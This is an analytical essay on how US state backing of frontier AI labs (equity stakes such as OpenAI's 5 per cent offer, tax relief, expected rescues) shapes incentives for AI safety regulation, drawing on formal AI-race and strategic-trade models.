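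The rest of the portfolio covers critical minerals, nuclear energy, defence, aviation, quantum computing and healthcare. Patterson also mentions AI, but the only frontier lab that she and Mallaby discuss is OpenAI, and the 5 per cent stake in it was still only an offer. The whole $26.7 billion portfolio is less than 4 per cent of what four technology companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. Even if holding shares makes a government lenient, that cannot yet explain American policy towards the labs, because the government holds no shares in them.

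A count of government shareholdings leaves out most public support. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax law of July 2025, a company can deduct the full cost of new equipment from its taxable profits in the first year instead of over several years. At the federal rate of 21 per cent, a profitable company that buys $100 billion of chips pays up to $21 billion less tax that year. It pays more in later years because it has already taken the deduction, so the benefit resembles an interest-free loan. A loss-making lab gains little from this directly, but the companies that build its data centres can gain much more. Federal contracts and quick permits are also worth money, and CFR's count does not include them.

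Two Gulf states have money in American frontier labs. MGX was among Stargate's first shareholders and, according to Reuters' report on the November round, also invested in OpenAI itself. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026, 15 per cent of a $20 billion round. Nairametrics expected that holding to convert into shares in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, after its merger with xAI.

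A foreign state that owns part of a lab loses money when regulators delay a release, just as a private investor does, but it cannot set American safety rules. Gulf governments may still influence those rules because they are also diplomatic partners and large customers for American chips. It is not known whether Abu Dhabi or Riyadh has ever used that position to argue against a safety restriction. At minimum, an American official who halts a lab's product now has to consider that an ally may complain as well as the company.

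### Why sunk capital makes waiting expensive

If a company buys $100 billion of equipment and writes it off in equal steps over five years, the equipment loses about $1.7 billion of book value every month, whether or not it does useful work. On the same assumption, Abilene, at $31.2 billion, would lose about $520 million a month. That figure is probably too high, because buildings last much longer than chips.

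While a release is delayed, the company can still use these chips to serve its existing models, train the next one or run the safety tests that caused the delay. If the delay idles a fifth of the $100 billion of equipment, the waste is about $330 million a month, compared with $1.7 billion if all of it sat idle.

Investment makes delay more expensive for an AI company because it turns costs the company could have avoided into costs it must pay regardless. The purchase price itself is a sunk cost, which economists would say should not affect whether the company accepts a delay, because the money is gone either way. A hypothetical model might bring in $2 billion a month and need $1.5 billion of computing power to serve its customers. If the lab rents that power by the month and can cancel, a month's delay costs it $0.5 billion. If it owns the equipment, or has signed a lease it must pay in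 any case, the same delay costs it $2 billion, less whatever it can earn by using the chips for something else. A delay for the same safety test can therefore cost the lab up to four times as much, which gives it that much more reason to oppose the test.

Freedom Bunker calculates that OpenAI had expected annualized revenue of about $62 billion in the fourth quarter, $12 billion more than it achieved, and says that the Journal's sources blamed the cool reception of a new model, GPT-6.2. A successful launch might therefore be worth around $1 billion a month. This is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate of what a delay would cost, because the source is weak and the figure comes from a model that sold badly rather than one that launched late. At that rate, delaying a launch for a 30-day safety test would be expensive for OpenAI but trivial compared with a computing bill of $750 billion or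 more.

Other companies would share the loss with OpenAI. Oracle owns the chips at most Stargate sites and SoftBank is to own those in Milam County and Ohio, so both depend on OpenAI's ability to pay for them. Banks have lent about $18 billion to the New Mexico project, and Kiến Thức reports that the loan trades below its face value because investors fear delays. Each new lender or landlord has a reason to tell officials that a restriction would be ruinous. Their warnings may matter more politically than the lab's own losses, since a lender can present itself as a bystander.

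So far, though, power supplies, permits and local opposition have caused the recorded delays at these sites. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reported that Texas stopped issuing permits for data-centre gas plants for two months before it approved a 2.6-gigawatt plant for the Shackelford site in November 2026. The state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on pausing all such permits. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres*, local opposition disrupted at least 45 American projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI responded by promising that residents would not pay for its electricity and admitting that some projects might be late. Investors evidently dislike such delays but can survive them, which weakens any claim that a month of safety testing would ruin the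 industry.

In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because of concerns about AI safety, although it needed the money. Staying private also lets a company avoid publishing detailed accounts, so safety may not have been the only reason.

### Expecting a rescue

A company can afford to owe this much if it believes somebody else will pay when things go wrong. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. Under a hard budget constraint, a company that cannot pay its bills closes. In *Economics of Shortage* (1980), he described how loss-making state companies in socialist economies rarely closed, because the authorities covered their losses with subsidies, tax relief, easy credit or higher prices. Managers learned to expect this support, so they invested too much and gave little attention to costs, knowing that they would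 be rewarded for growth and would not go bankrupt if they failed.

A government can end up in this position without intending to be generous. Suppose it has spent $10 billion on a project that is worthless unless finished, and another $5 billion would produce something worth $7 billion. Stopping would lose the full $10 billion, while finishing would lose $8 billion, because the government would have spent $15 billion and got back $7 billion. The government therefore pays, even though it would have refused the project at the start had it known the full cost. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin built a formal model on this logic in 1995. A manager who expects the government to pay again has little reason to spend the initial money carefully.

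A company's budget constraint is soft only when support grows with its losses. An ordinary subsidy does not soften it. If a government pays a fixed amount per data centre and never more, a badly run company can still fail.

The effect of an expected rescue on safety depends on what the state would be paying for. The government has good reason to insist on testing before release if taxpayers would bear the damage from an accident. But if taxpayers have guaranteed a lab's debts, the government has reason to keep the lab's revenue flowing, because suspending a product would threaten the public budget. A guarantee on data-centre loans would therefore push officials to be more lenient just as the lab had become more willing to take risks.

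OpenAI came close to publicly asking for such a guarantee. At a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November 2025, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government to help finance its chips, and mentioned a government "backstop" that would make borrowing cheaper. Within hours she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, ruled out a federal bailout for AI. He reasoned that the country had at least five major frontier labs and that if one failed, others would take its place. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

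Sacks's denial is stronger than most official ones because he gives a reason, and the reason is sound for a single company. Mallaby makes the same point in the podcast, doubting that OpenAI's disappearance would matter much when the United States has several leading labs. But the argument does not cover a crisis that hits all the labs at once, which is quite possible when they share suppliers, lenders and investors. Denials made in good times are also weak evidence. Washington had not promised to rescue the insurer AIG before 2008, yet by Patterson's account the government ended up with about 92 per cent of the company.

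OpenAI's disavowal was also narrower than it sounded. Nine days before Friar spoke, the company had asked the White House in a letter to extend a 35 per cent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers, and to offer loans and loan guarantees to manufacturers in the supply chain. These measures would lower OpenAI's costs but not protect it from failure, so they are not a soft budget constraint by Kornai's definition.

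At least some lenders expect to bear losses, because lenders who were confident of a rescue would not sell the New Mexico loan at a discount. The fall in the valuation that OpenAI could obtain is weaker evidence about whether investors expect a rescue, because rescues usually protect creditors and leave shareholders with little.

The state could still keep a company in business by finding it customers. Mallaby reads OpenAI's offer of shares as a signal to investors that the government would act as the company's "chief salesperson" and steer contracts to it. He cites a New York Times report that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called technology executives, including Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and asked them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Intel was struggling at the time, so Lutnick's calls look much more like Kornai's soft budget constraint than anything the government has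 yet done for OpenAI.

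## What formal models say about subsidies, rivalry and safety

State backing changes how labs compete as well as how carefully they spend. It can put one lab ahead of its rivals, lower costs for all of them, or turn a commercial rivalry into a national one. Researchers have modelled such contests mathematically, usually by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. These models omit most of politics, but they show which assumptions lead a developer to cut corners on safety or a government to let it.

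### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and a disaster follows with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

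A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range up to µ, so µ determines how much skill matters. Precautions can set a team back by at most one point, so they barely affect the race if µ is 10 but nearly decide it if µ is 0.1.

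Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). The same reasoning gives an answer for each level of information:

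- **No information.** Every team chooses s = µ/(en), and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, all teams choose complete safety.
- **Private information.** A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). The chance of disaster is 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] while µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] above that.
- **Public information.** If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] while µ is below e. Above that, the formula gains the term (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ].

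With µ set at 1, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of capability (µ) at 5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

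The model doesn't include a government, but state backing could change several of its quantities. A government that merges its labs into one champion reduces n, while each additional country that builds its own champion increases it. Treating a foreign lab's success as a national defeat raises e. In the table, raising e from 0.5 to 1 adds 11 to 50 percentage points to the risk.

Backing can also change the lead, Δ, which determines safety when capabilities are public. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the second team can win by choosing a level Δ lower, for a payoff of s − Δ, or let the leader win, for a payoff of (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so at that level the second team has no reason to cut its safety further. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Backing that doubles the lead to 0.6 lowers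 the chance to 40 per cent, while helping the second team catch up raises it. At e = 1 the leader gives up its entire lead for safety, since its score then equals the second team's capability, which is the opposite of what politicians recommend when they say that the country must keep its lead at all costs.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk is always lowest when nobody knows any team's capability, which suggests that publishing test results could intensify a race. That is another reason for labs to report the results to the government in confidence. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements need. A later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that publishing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

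The model's weakest assumption is that the race has a single finish line. Real labs release one model after another, lose first place and regain it, and can learn from accidents that are not catastrophic. The model fits best if one system would give its owner a decisive and permanent advantage. Otherwise, the percentages exaggerate the danger, because a team that comes second can still earn money and try again.

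### Cheaper computing power for one lab or for all

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models subsidies directly. In the model, each developer buys computing power at a given price and divides it between performance and safety. Performance is p = B·Xₚ^β and safety is s = A·Xₛ^α·p^−θ, where Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of computing power used for each. A and B measure how productive the developer is at safety and performance, respectively, and α and β measure how quickly each grows with computing power. The exponent θ represents what researchers call the safety tax. When θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe.

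Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Its safety, s, is the odds that it does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 per cent chance of safety. In the basic version any developer can cause a disaster, while in a variant only the winner can. The winner receives a fixed prize if there is no disaster, and everyone suffers a loss if there is one.

When identical developers all pay the same price, cheaper computing power lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is smaller. For example, if two labs each have s = 9, the chance of no disaster is 81 per cent. Suppose both then buy four times as much computing power and divide it in the same proportions. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, s halves and the chance of no disaster falls to 67 per cent. If θ is 0.5 instead, s rises by about 41 per cent and the chance rises to 86 per cent.

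Much American backing is of this general kind, since tax relief and faster permits for data centres help several labs at once. Whether it makes AI safer therefore depends on how hard it is to make stronger models safe. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness improve at similar rates as language models grow, but concede that there is much less research on how safety scales than on how performance scales.

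A subsidy to a single developer can have opposite effects depending on its size. As the developer's price for computing power falls, safety at first declines unless θ is low. With a large enough subsidy, rivals can no longer compete in practice, so the favoured developer can spend its cheap computing power on safety, and the chance of disaster approaches zero. A government that gives its champion moderate help may therefore make the race more dangerous, even though much more help would have made everyone safer.

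The effect of a subsidy also depends on which developer receives it. Jensen and colleagues modelled two developers, one twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and let a subsidised developer pay half price. When the safety tax was moderately high, the best policy was to subsidise only the more productive developer, because widening its lead reduced the pressure on it. When the tax was very high, no subsidy was best. When the tax was low, the best policy depended on the details, and widening the gap could backfire by making the weaker developer cut corners on safety.

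In the model, subsidising the more careful developer is reliably better only under narrow conditions. The rival must believe that safety is far easier to achieve than the careful developer does, and the winner must be the only one able to cause a disaster. If the developers differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less careful one, because a careless developer that falls behind will sacrifice much more safety to catch up than a careful one would. Choosing the most responsible lab as a national champion may therefore not make AI safer.

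These results are regularities found by a computer search for equilibria at many combinations of values, and they have not been proved mathematically. The weakest assumption behind the large-subsidy result is that the prize is fixed. A real lab earns more from a better model even when it has no competitors, so a heavily subsidised champion would still have a reason to favour performance. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not strictly hold in that case. They suggest that future models examine contracts in which a developer gets cheaper computing power in return for a promised level of safety. Such a contract would not depend on the champion choosing safety once its rivals had given up.

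The model also assumes that only one funder offers subsidies and that this funder wants safety. If a foreign government matched the subsidy to protect its own champion, neither lab would get the overwhelming advantage on which the result depends.

### Two governments with a champion each

*Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer, 1984) explains why rival governments might subsidise their exporters. In the simplest version of the model, a home firm and a foreign firm sell the same product in a third country. The home government first announces a subsidy per unit, and both firms then choose how much to produce. The government wants to maximise national income, which here means the home firm's profit minus the cost of the subsidy.

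Suppose two firms, one home and one foreign, sell at a price of 13 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. Each firm's most profitable output is half the difference between 12 and its rival's output, so both produce 4, the price is 5, and each earns 16. A formula in *Strategic Trade Policy*, Brander's (1995) survey of this literature, gives the best subsidy for the home government as 3 per unit. The home firm then produces 6, and its rival, expecting to face a larger competitor, cuts back to 3. Home national income, net of the subsidy, rises from 16 to 18, while the foreign firm's profit falls to 9.

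The foreign government can do the same. If each government chooses its best subsidy given the other's, both pay 2.4 per unit and each country ends up with 11.5, compared with 16 when neither subsidizes. But a country that stopped on its own would get only 10.2. Both would gain from an agreement to stop, but each would then be tempted to break it, so Brander and Spencer expected trade rules against subsidies to need regular reinforcement.

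A government following this logic would not support a struggling company, because the best subsidy is larger when the home firm's costs are lower relative to its rival's. That counts against backing a weak national lab, at least if the goal is to win profits from foreigners.

### Restricting one firm or both

A safety restriction that raises a firm's costs works like a subsidy in reverse. Suppose it adds 1 to the cost of each unit:

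| Who bears the safety cost | Home output | Foreign output | Price | Home profit | Foreign profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 4 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| Home firm only | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 11.1 | 18.8 |
| Both firms | 3.7 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 13.4 | 13.4 |

A unilateral restriction costs the home firm 4.9, while a coordinated one costs it 2.6. A little under half of the unilateral loss therefore arises because the rival is unrestricted, and the rest comes from the cost of safety itself. Even if the same rule bound its rival, the firm would still lose money and might look for another reason to oppose the rule.

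The table leaves out the harm that a restriction prevents. Suppose that restricting either firm spares each country harm worth 3, as it might if an unsafe product endangered people everywhere. If the home government acts alone, it loses 4.9 in profit and gains 3 in safety, so it prefers not to act. If both governments act, each loses 2.6 and gains 6. Both would therefore benefit from an agreement, but neither would restrict its own firm without one. This holds whenever the harm prevented is worth between about 1.3 and 4.9 to each country. Below 1.3, even a coordinated restriction isn't worth the lost profit. Above 5.3, a government is better off restricting its firm whatever the other does.

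If the harm is worth between 4.9 and 5.3, a government would restrict its firm only if the other did not, because a firm loses more profit by joining a restriction than by starting one. Once the home firm is restricted, the foreign firm earns 18.8 and would lose 5.3 by accepting the same rule. It would lose 4.9 by accepting the rule first, when neither firm was restricted. Restricting first therefore makes the rival slightly less willing to follow, unless it also persuades the rival that the danger is real. For the same reason, a government that breaks an agreement gains 5.3 in profit, so with harm worth 3 its net gain is 2.3. Coordination therefore needs some way to detect and punish violations.

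### Lax standards as a hidden subsidy

In *Strategic Environmental-Policy and International-Trade*, Barrett (1994) modelled why a government might set a weak pollution standard for an exporter. A standard is weak here if the last unit of pollution it allows does more damage than it would cost to prevent. Such a standard lowers the firm's costs, which helps it take business from foreign rivals. But Barrett found that an export or research subsidy improves competitiveness more efficiently.

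To see why, suppose in the two-firm example that each unit the home firm sells without the safety measure does 1.1 of harm at home, and that preventing the harm costs 1 per unit, so the measure is worth having. A government that cannot subsidise the firm will still not impose it, because the firm's profit would fall by 4.9 to prevent 4.4 of harm on four units. It stays lax until the harm reaches about 1.22 per unit. A government that can also choose the best subsidy imposes the measure as soon as the harm exceeds 1, because a subsidy is a better way than lax rules to help the firm win sales.

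In this model, open financial backing removes the trade motive for regulating a champion lightly. A government that gives its labs money should find it easier to regulate them than one that can only offer them light rules. Real governments may not behave this way if raising money is expensive. Brander cites estimates that each dollar of public spending costs the economy between $1.17 and $1.56, because taxes distort what people do. In the example, a subsidy stops being worthwhile once a dollar costs more than $1.33. Above that level, a government would be left with the lax standard, which does harm but requires no public spending.

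In this model, state ownership alone does not change the government's incentive to accept a restriction, because the government counts all of the firm's profit as national income, whether it goes to private shareholders or to the treasury. If the state bought the whole firm from its own citizens, a unilateral restriction would still cost the country 4.9. Arguing that public shareholding makes a government more lenient therefore requires a reason from outside the model, for instance that officials care more about public revenue than about private profit.

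Foreign ownership does make a difference, because profits that go abroad don't count as national income. If foreigners held a quarter of the firm, the government would count only 3.7 of the 4.9 as a loss and would be more willing to restrict the firm. By this logic, Gulf investment in American labs should make Washington slightly less protective of them.

### When firms compete on price

The case for lax standards depends on firms choosing quantities. In *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly*, Eaton and Grossman showed that if firms choose prices instead, a government should generally tax its exporter rather than subsidise it. Barrett likewise found that a government may do best with a strong standard, one that costs more than the damage it prevents, depending on how firms compete and how many there are.

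The result reverses because the rival responds differently. Suppose that each firm sells 13 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price, and that each unit costs 1. Both charge 5, sell 8 and earn 32. A safety cost of 1 per unit on the home firm alone would reduce its profit to 24.5 if the rival kept its price at 5. But when the home firm raises its price, the rival faces less price competition and raises its own a little, so the home firm earns 25.0. In the earlier example, the home firm would have earned 12.3 if the rival had kept its output at 4, but the rival expanded and reduced that profit to 11.1.

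Under price competition, the government would impose the safety cost of 1 even if each unit caused only 0.9 in harm, because doing so would prevent 7.2 in harm and reduce the firm's profit by 7.0. The firm still does better under coordination, earning 26.9 when both firms bear the cost. A coordinated restriction therefore has an advantage over a unilateral one in both examples, but the argument for lax standards holds in only one.

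It is hard to say whether AI firms compete on price or on quantity, and Bian, Head and Orr remark that industries are not labelled by how their firms compete. Labs commit to data centres years in advance, which resembles a choice of quantity, but they also undercut each other's prices for using finished models. The distinction matters less for research. Brander describes work by Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger in which one firm's research discourages its rival's research whether the two later compete on price or on quantity, provided that research lowers expected costs without making them more uncertain. A government therefore has a fairly robust reason to support its champion's research. By extension, it should be more tempted to be lenient about limits on training than about limits on how a company sells a finished model.

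The case for leniency also depends on the number of firms. In the quantity example, a government with a single champion gains from applying the safety cost once the harm exceeds 1.22 per unit. If three home firms face one foreign firm, the threshold for applying the cost to all three falls to 0.73. With three firms on each side, it is 0.95. The home firms compete partly against one another, so a rule that makes all of them produce less also supports the price they receive. On this reasoning, the United States, which has several frontier labs, has less reason to be lenient than a country with only one.

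Apart from the form of competition, the weakest assumption in this theory is that the government moves first and keeps its word. Brander discusses a model by Carmichael in which firms set their prices before the government sets its subsidy. The home firm raises its price because it knows that officials will offset the increase to protect sales abroad, and the government is "trapped by its own good intentions". Labs that sign data centre contracts before a safety rule exists could put officials in a similar position, because a strict rule would then damage investments that the government wants to succeed. If the government announces the rule before labs commit their money, they can plan for its cost.

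## What an equity stake does to a government that regulates the company

Whether owning shares in a company makes a government regulate it more leniently depends largely on whether officials care more about the treasury's money than about private profit. The question became practical in July 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5 per cent of the company. At the time, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely.

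### From a wealth fund to an offer of shares

Altman suggested government stakes in the major AI companies to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to Miami Herald's *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs*, a Bloomberg story. In April 2026, OpenAI published a related idea in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of proposals that it called "early and exploratory". The document proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a share in growth driven by AI. The fund would hold a mix of long-term assets in both AI companies and the wider economy, The Decoder reported. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the reasoning is that as machines do more of the work, income shifts from workers to the owners of the machines, so more people need to be owners.

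In early June Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, proposed that the leading AI companies hand over half of their shares. Altman met Sanders that week, and two days later Trump told reporters that the public might become "a partner with the companies". The 5 per cent offer followed in July. The news site SAN reported that Altman wanted Google, Meta, Anthropic and other American developers to give the same proportion. The shares would go into a fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays each resident a yearly dividend.

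Anthropic had held no talks about government ownership, a source told Reuters, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Amodei had written in June that the government could pay for income support by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax, and he mentioned capital accounts for citizens as another possibility. His company therefore supports sharing the gains, though apparently not through this offer.

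No agreement had followed by early December. Trump told TIME in September that he would not nationalise the labs, according to Stan's (2026) *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Asked about taking shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that in November he said he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as insider trading.

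The government would probably need an act of Congress to take a stake in the AI labs. It bought its Intel shares with money from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chip factories, and has no similar fund for AI labs. A lawsuit challenges even the Intel purchase, on the ground that only Congress can authorise the government to become part-owner of a listed company. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, expects them to examine the existing stakes closely.

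### Generosity or insurance

OpenAI's offer, which it describes as a way to share the gains from AI, would share very little on its own. Five per cent of the company, then valued at $852 billion, would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of its value each year, each person would get about $6 a year. The sums become large only if other companies join. Mallaby calculated that 5 per cent of the twelve biggest American AI companies, among which he included Apple, would be worth a little under $20,000 for each citizen under 18. He thought this single payment would be too small to make up for a badly damaged career.

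The other reading is that OpenAI wants to win favour with its regulator. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reports that investors said the offer looked like a publicity stunt, and that one who holds shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move". Hillman, the CFR researcher who tracks government shareholdings, sees the offer as political insurance, as Kalash does. In the podcast with Patterson and Mallaby, he gives two tests that most of the government's deals pass: the industry matters strategically, and private investors won't supply enough money. OpenAI passes the first but has trouble with the second, since private investors have given it tens of billions of dollars.

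Altman raised the idea more than a year before the White House began deciding when his models could come out, so he cannot have meant it as a way to influence those decisions. This counts somewhat against the cynical reading, though he may also have wanted goodwill from a new administration. The effect on the government would be the same whatever he intended.

### What a restriction would cost the shareholder

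If a safety restriction reduced OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, a 5 per cent holding would lose about $4.3 billion at the $852 billion valuation, or $6.3 billion at November's valuation of $1.25 trillion. The federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, so even the larger loss is less than a thousandth of that.

A safety restriction would probably have to halt training for a long time, or ban a very profitable use, to reduce OpenAI's value by a tenth. Most restrictions would cost far less. If delaying a launch by a month costs OpenAI $1 billion, a 30-day test before launch costs a 5 per cent shareholder $50 million.

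The government already has a larger financial interest in the company through corporate tax than a 5 per cent stake would give it. Of every $100 in taxable profit, $21 goes to federal corporate tax, and a 5 per cent shareholder's part of the remaining $79 is $3.95. The stake therefore raises the public's share of the profit from 21 per cent to about 25 per cent. If investors value OpenAI at $852 billion because of the after-tax profits they expect, the future tax on those profits is worth 21/79 of that, or about $226 billion. A 10 per cent fall in expected profits would then cost the treasury $22.6 billion in future tax, whether or not it held shares. A government that would soften a safety rule to avoid losing $4.3 billion on its shares should already have softened it to avoid losing $22.6 billion in tax.

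That comparison probably overstates the tax. OpenAI is losing money, and it can deduct past losses and the cost of equipment from later profits. At an effective rate of 10 per cent, the future tax would be worth about $95 billion, which is still more than twice the value of the stake.

The comparison has a more serious problem, which is that the tax applies to every American lab, while the offered shares are in only one. When customers leave OpenAI for Anthropic or Google, the treasury can collect the tax from those companies instead. If American rivals gain 80 per cent of the value OpenAI loses, restricting OpenAI costs the treasury only about $4.5 billion in future tax at the full rate. A 5 per cent stake nearly doubles that loss. A stake in a single lab therefore matters most when officials consider an order against that lab alone.

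Including OpenAI's rivals, as Altman wants, would change this. If the government held 5 per cent of every lab, an order against OpenAI would lose it $4.3 billion on its OpenAI shares but gain it $3.4 billion on the others, for a net cost of less than $1 billion. But a coordinated rule that lowered the value of every lab would reduce all its holdings, with no offsetting gains. Officials would therefore have less reason to favour one lab but more reason to avoid rules that bind them all. Most proposed safety laws bind all the leading developers, so stakes in every lab may be worse for safety than a stake in OpenAI alone.

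### A price that everyone can see

Equity may influence officials more than tax does because its value is public. Anyone can look up the value of the government's Intel shares, but nobody publishes a daily estimate of the tax Intel will pay over the next twenty years. The government paid $8.9 billion for the shares, and their value rose to as much as $61 billion before a sell-off brought it down to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Trump told TIME that the stake had made about "$60 billion", and in June he joked that he "should be a stockbroker". A president who has taken credit for such gains can expect to be blamed if a safety order lowers the share price.

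He might also survive the blame. The sell-off cost the government about $20 billion on paper, nearly five times the loss in the OpenAI example. OpenAI is still private, so its price is visible mainly when it raises money. A month's delay would be very hard to detect in a valuation that rose from $852 billion to $1.25 trillion between March and November. Once it lists its shares, investors will react to a safety order within minutes, putting more pressure on officials.

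The government is unlikely to turn much of this wealth into cash. If it sold a large part of its Intel holding, investors would read the sale as a loss of confidence and the price would fall. A stake in OpenAI would probably pay no dividends for years. Fortune (2026) calls a public stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". That description is unfair to the July offer, under which OpenAI would receive no cash for the shares. It would be accurate if officials later supported the company to protect the value of the government's holding, which is one way a soft budget constraint can develop.

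If Washington took a stake in OpenAI and then regulated it leniently, it would be difficult to prove that the stake was the reason. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) argues that a stake would give the government a financial incentive to help the labs grow, but adds that this fits Trump's existing hands-off policy. He opposed regulation before the government owned any part of a lab.

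Nvidia offers a better test, because the government already takes a cut of some of the company's chip sales to China. Every export licence it refuses for those chips therefore costs it money. The H200 approvals are consistent with that incentive, though Nvidia's lobbying could explain them equally well. Trump also owns Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, according to financial disclosures cited by CBS News. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently. A president's private holding is a separate conflict of interest, and moving the public's shares into a better-designed fund would not resolve it.

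### Shares without control and control without shares

The deals with Intel and US Steel show that a government can have a financial interest in a company without controlling it, or some control without a financial interest. The US government owns shares in Intel but has no board seat. It may buy another 5 per cent of the shares if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel was buying US Steel, the government took a golden share, which gives it no stake in the profits but lets it veto plant closures and certain other decisions.

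| Arrangement | Financial interest in the company's value | Formal power over its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2025 | About 9.9 per cent | No board seat |
| US Steel, 2025 | None | Veto over plant closures and some other decisions |
| OpenAI's offer, 2026 | 5 per cent | Not settled |
| Sanders's bill, 2026 | 50 per cent | Half the votes, and directors on the board |
| Non-voting shares in an independent fund | Depends on the size of the holding | None |

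The Intel arrangement looks like the worst of these for safety. It gives the government a reason to want a higher share price but no formal say over how the company behaves. A golden share in a lab could instead let officials block the release of a model that had failed its tests, without losing money as investors.

Officials' use of such a veto would depend on their goals. The Trump administration protected jobs when it used its US Steel share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to R Street, a free-market think tank. A president who believes that speed wins the AI race might never block a release, but could use a veto to bargain over what a model may say about politics. R Street considers this the greatest danger because people rely on AI systems to form their beliefs.

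R Street weakens its argument by using "golden share" for any minority stake with political influence. Its main example is Renault, but the French state held ordinary shares in that company. In 2015 France spent about $1.3 billion to raise its holding temporarily from 15 to almost 20 per cent. It then used the larger holding, together with a law that gives long-term shareholders double votes, to defeat the board's plan to keep one vote per share. The case still shows that a government with a small stake can buy more when it wants to win a particular vote.

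A government can also apply pressure without owning shares. Days before the US agreed to take a stake in Intel, Trump called for the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. The White House influenced the release of GPT-5.6 without holding any stake in OpenAI.

### Sanders's case for public control

Sanders wants the public to gain both money and power over the labs by owning part of them. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes him as saying his plan would give people "the ability to stand up and say no". His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require companies with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue to pay a tax in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more and give them to the Treasury for nothing in return, leaving the existing owners with half of the company. Whenever it issued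 more shares later, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number.

A seven-member commission would vote these shares and choose directors for the companies' boards. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, subject to Senate confirmation, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies or have worked for one in the previous two years.

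The financial conflict of interest would be ten times as large as under OpenAI's offer. Half of OpenAI would be worth $426 billion at the March valuation, so a restriction that reduced the company's value by 10 per cent would cost the fund $42.6 billion. To counter this, the bill would let the fund's directors put public safety, workers' welfare and the environment ahead of the company's profits, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

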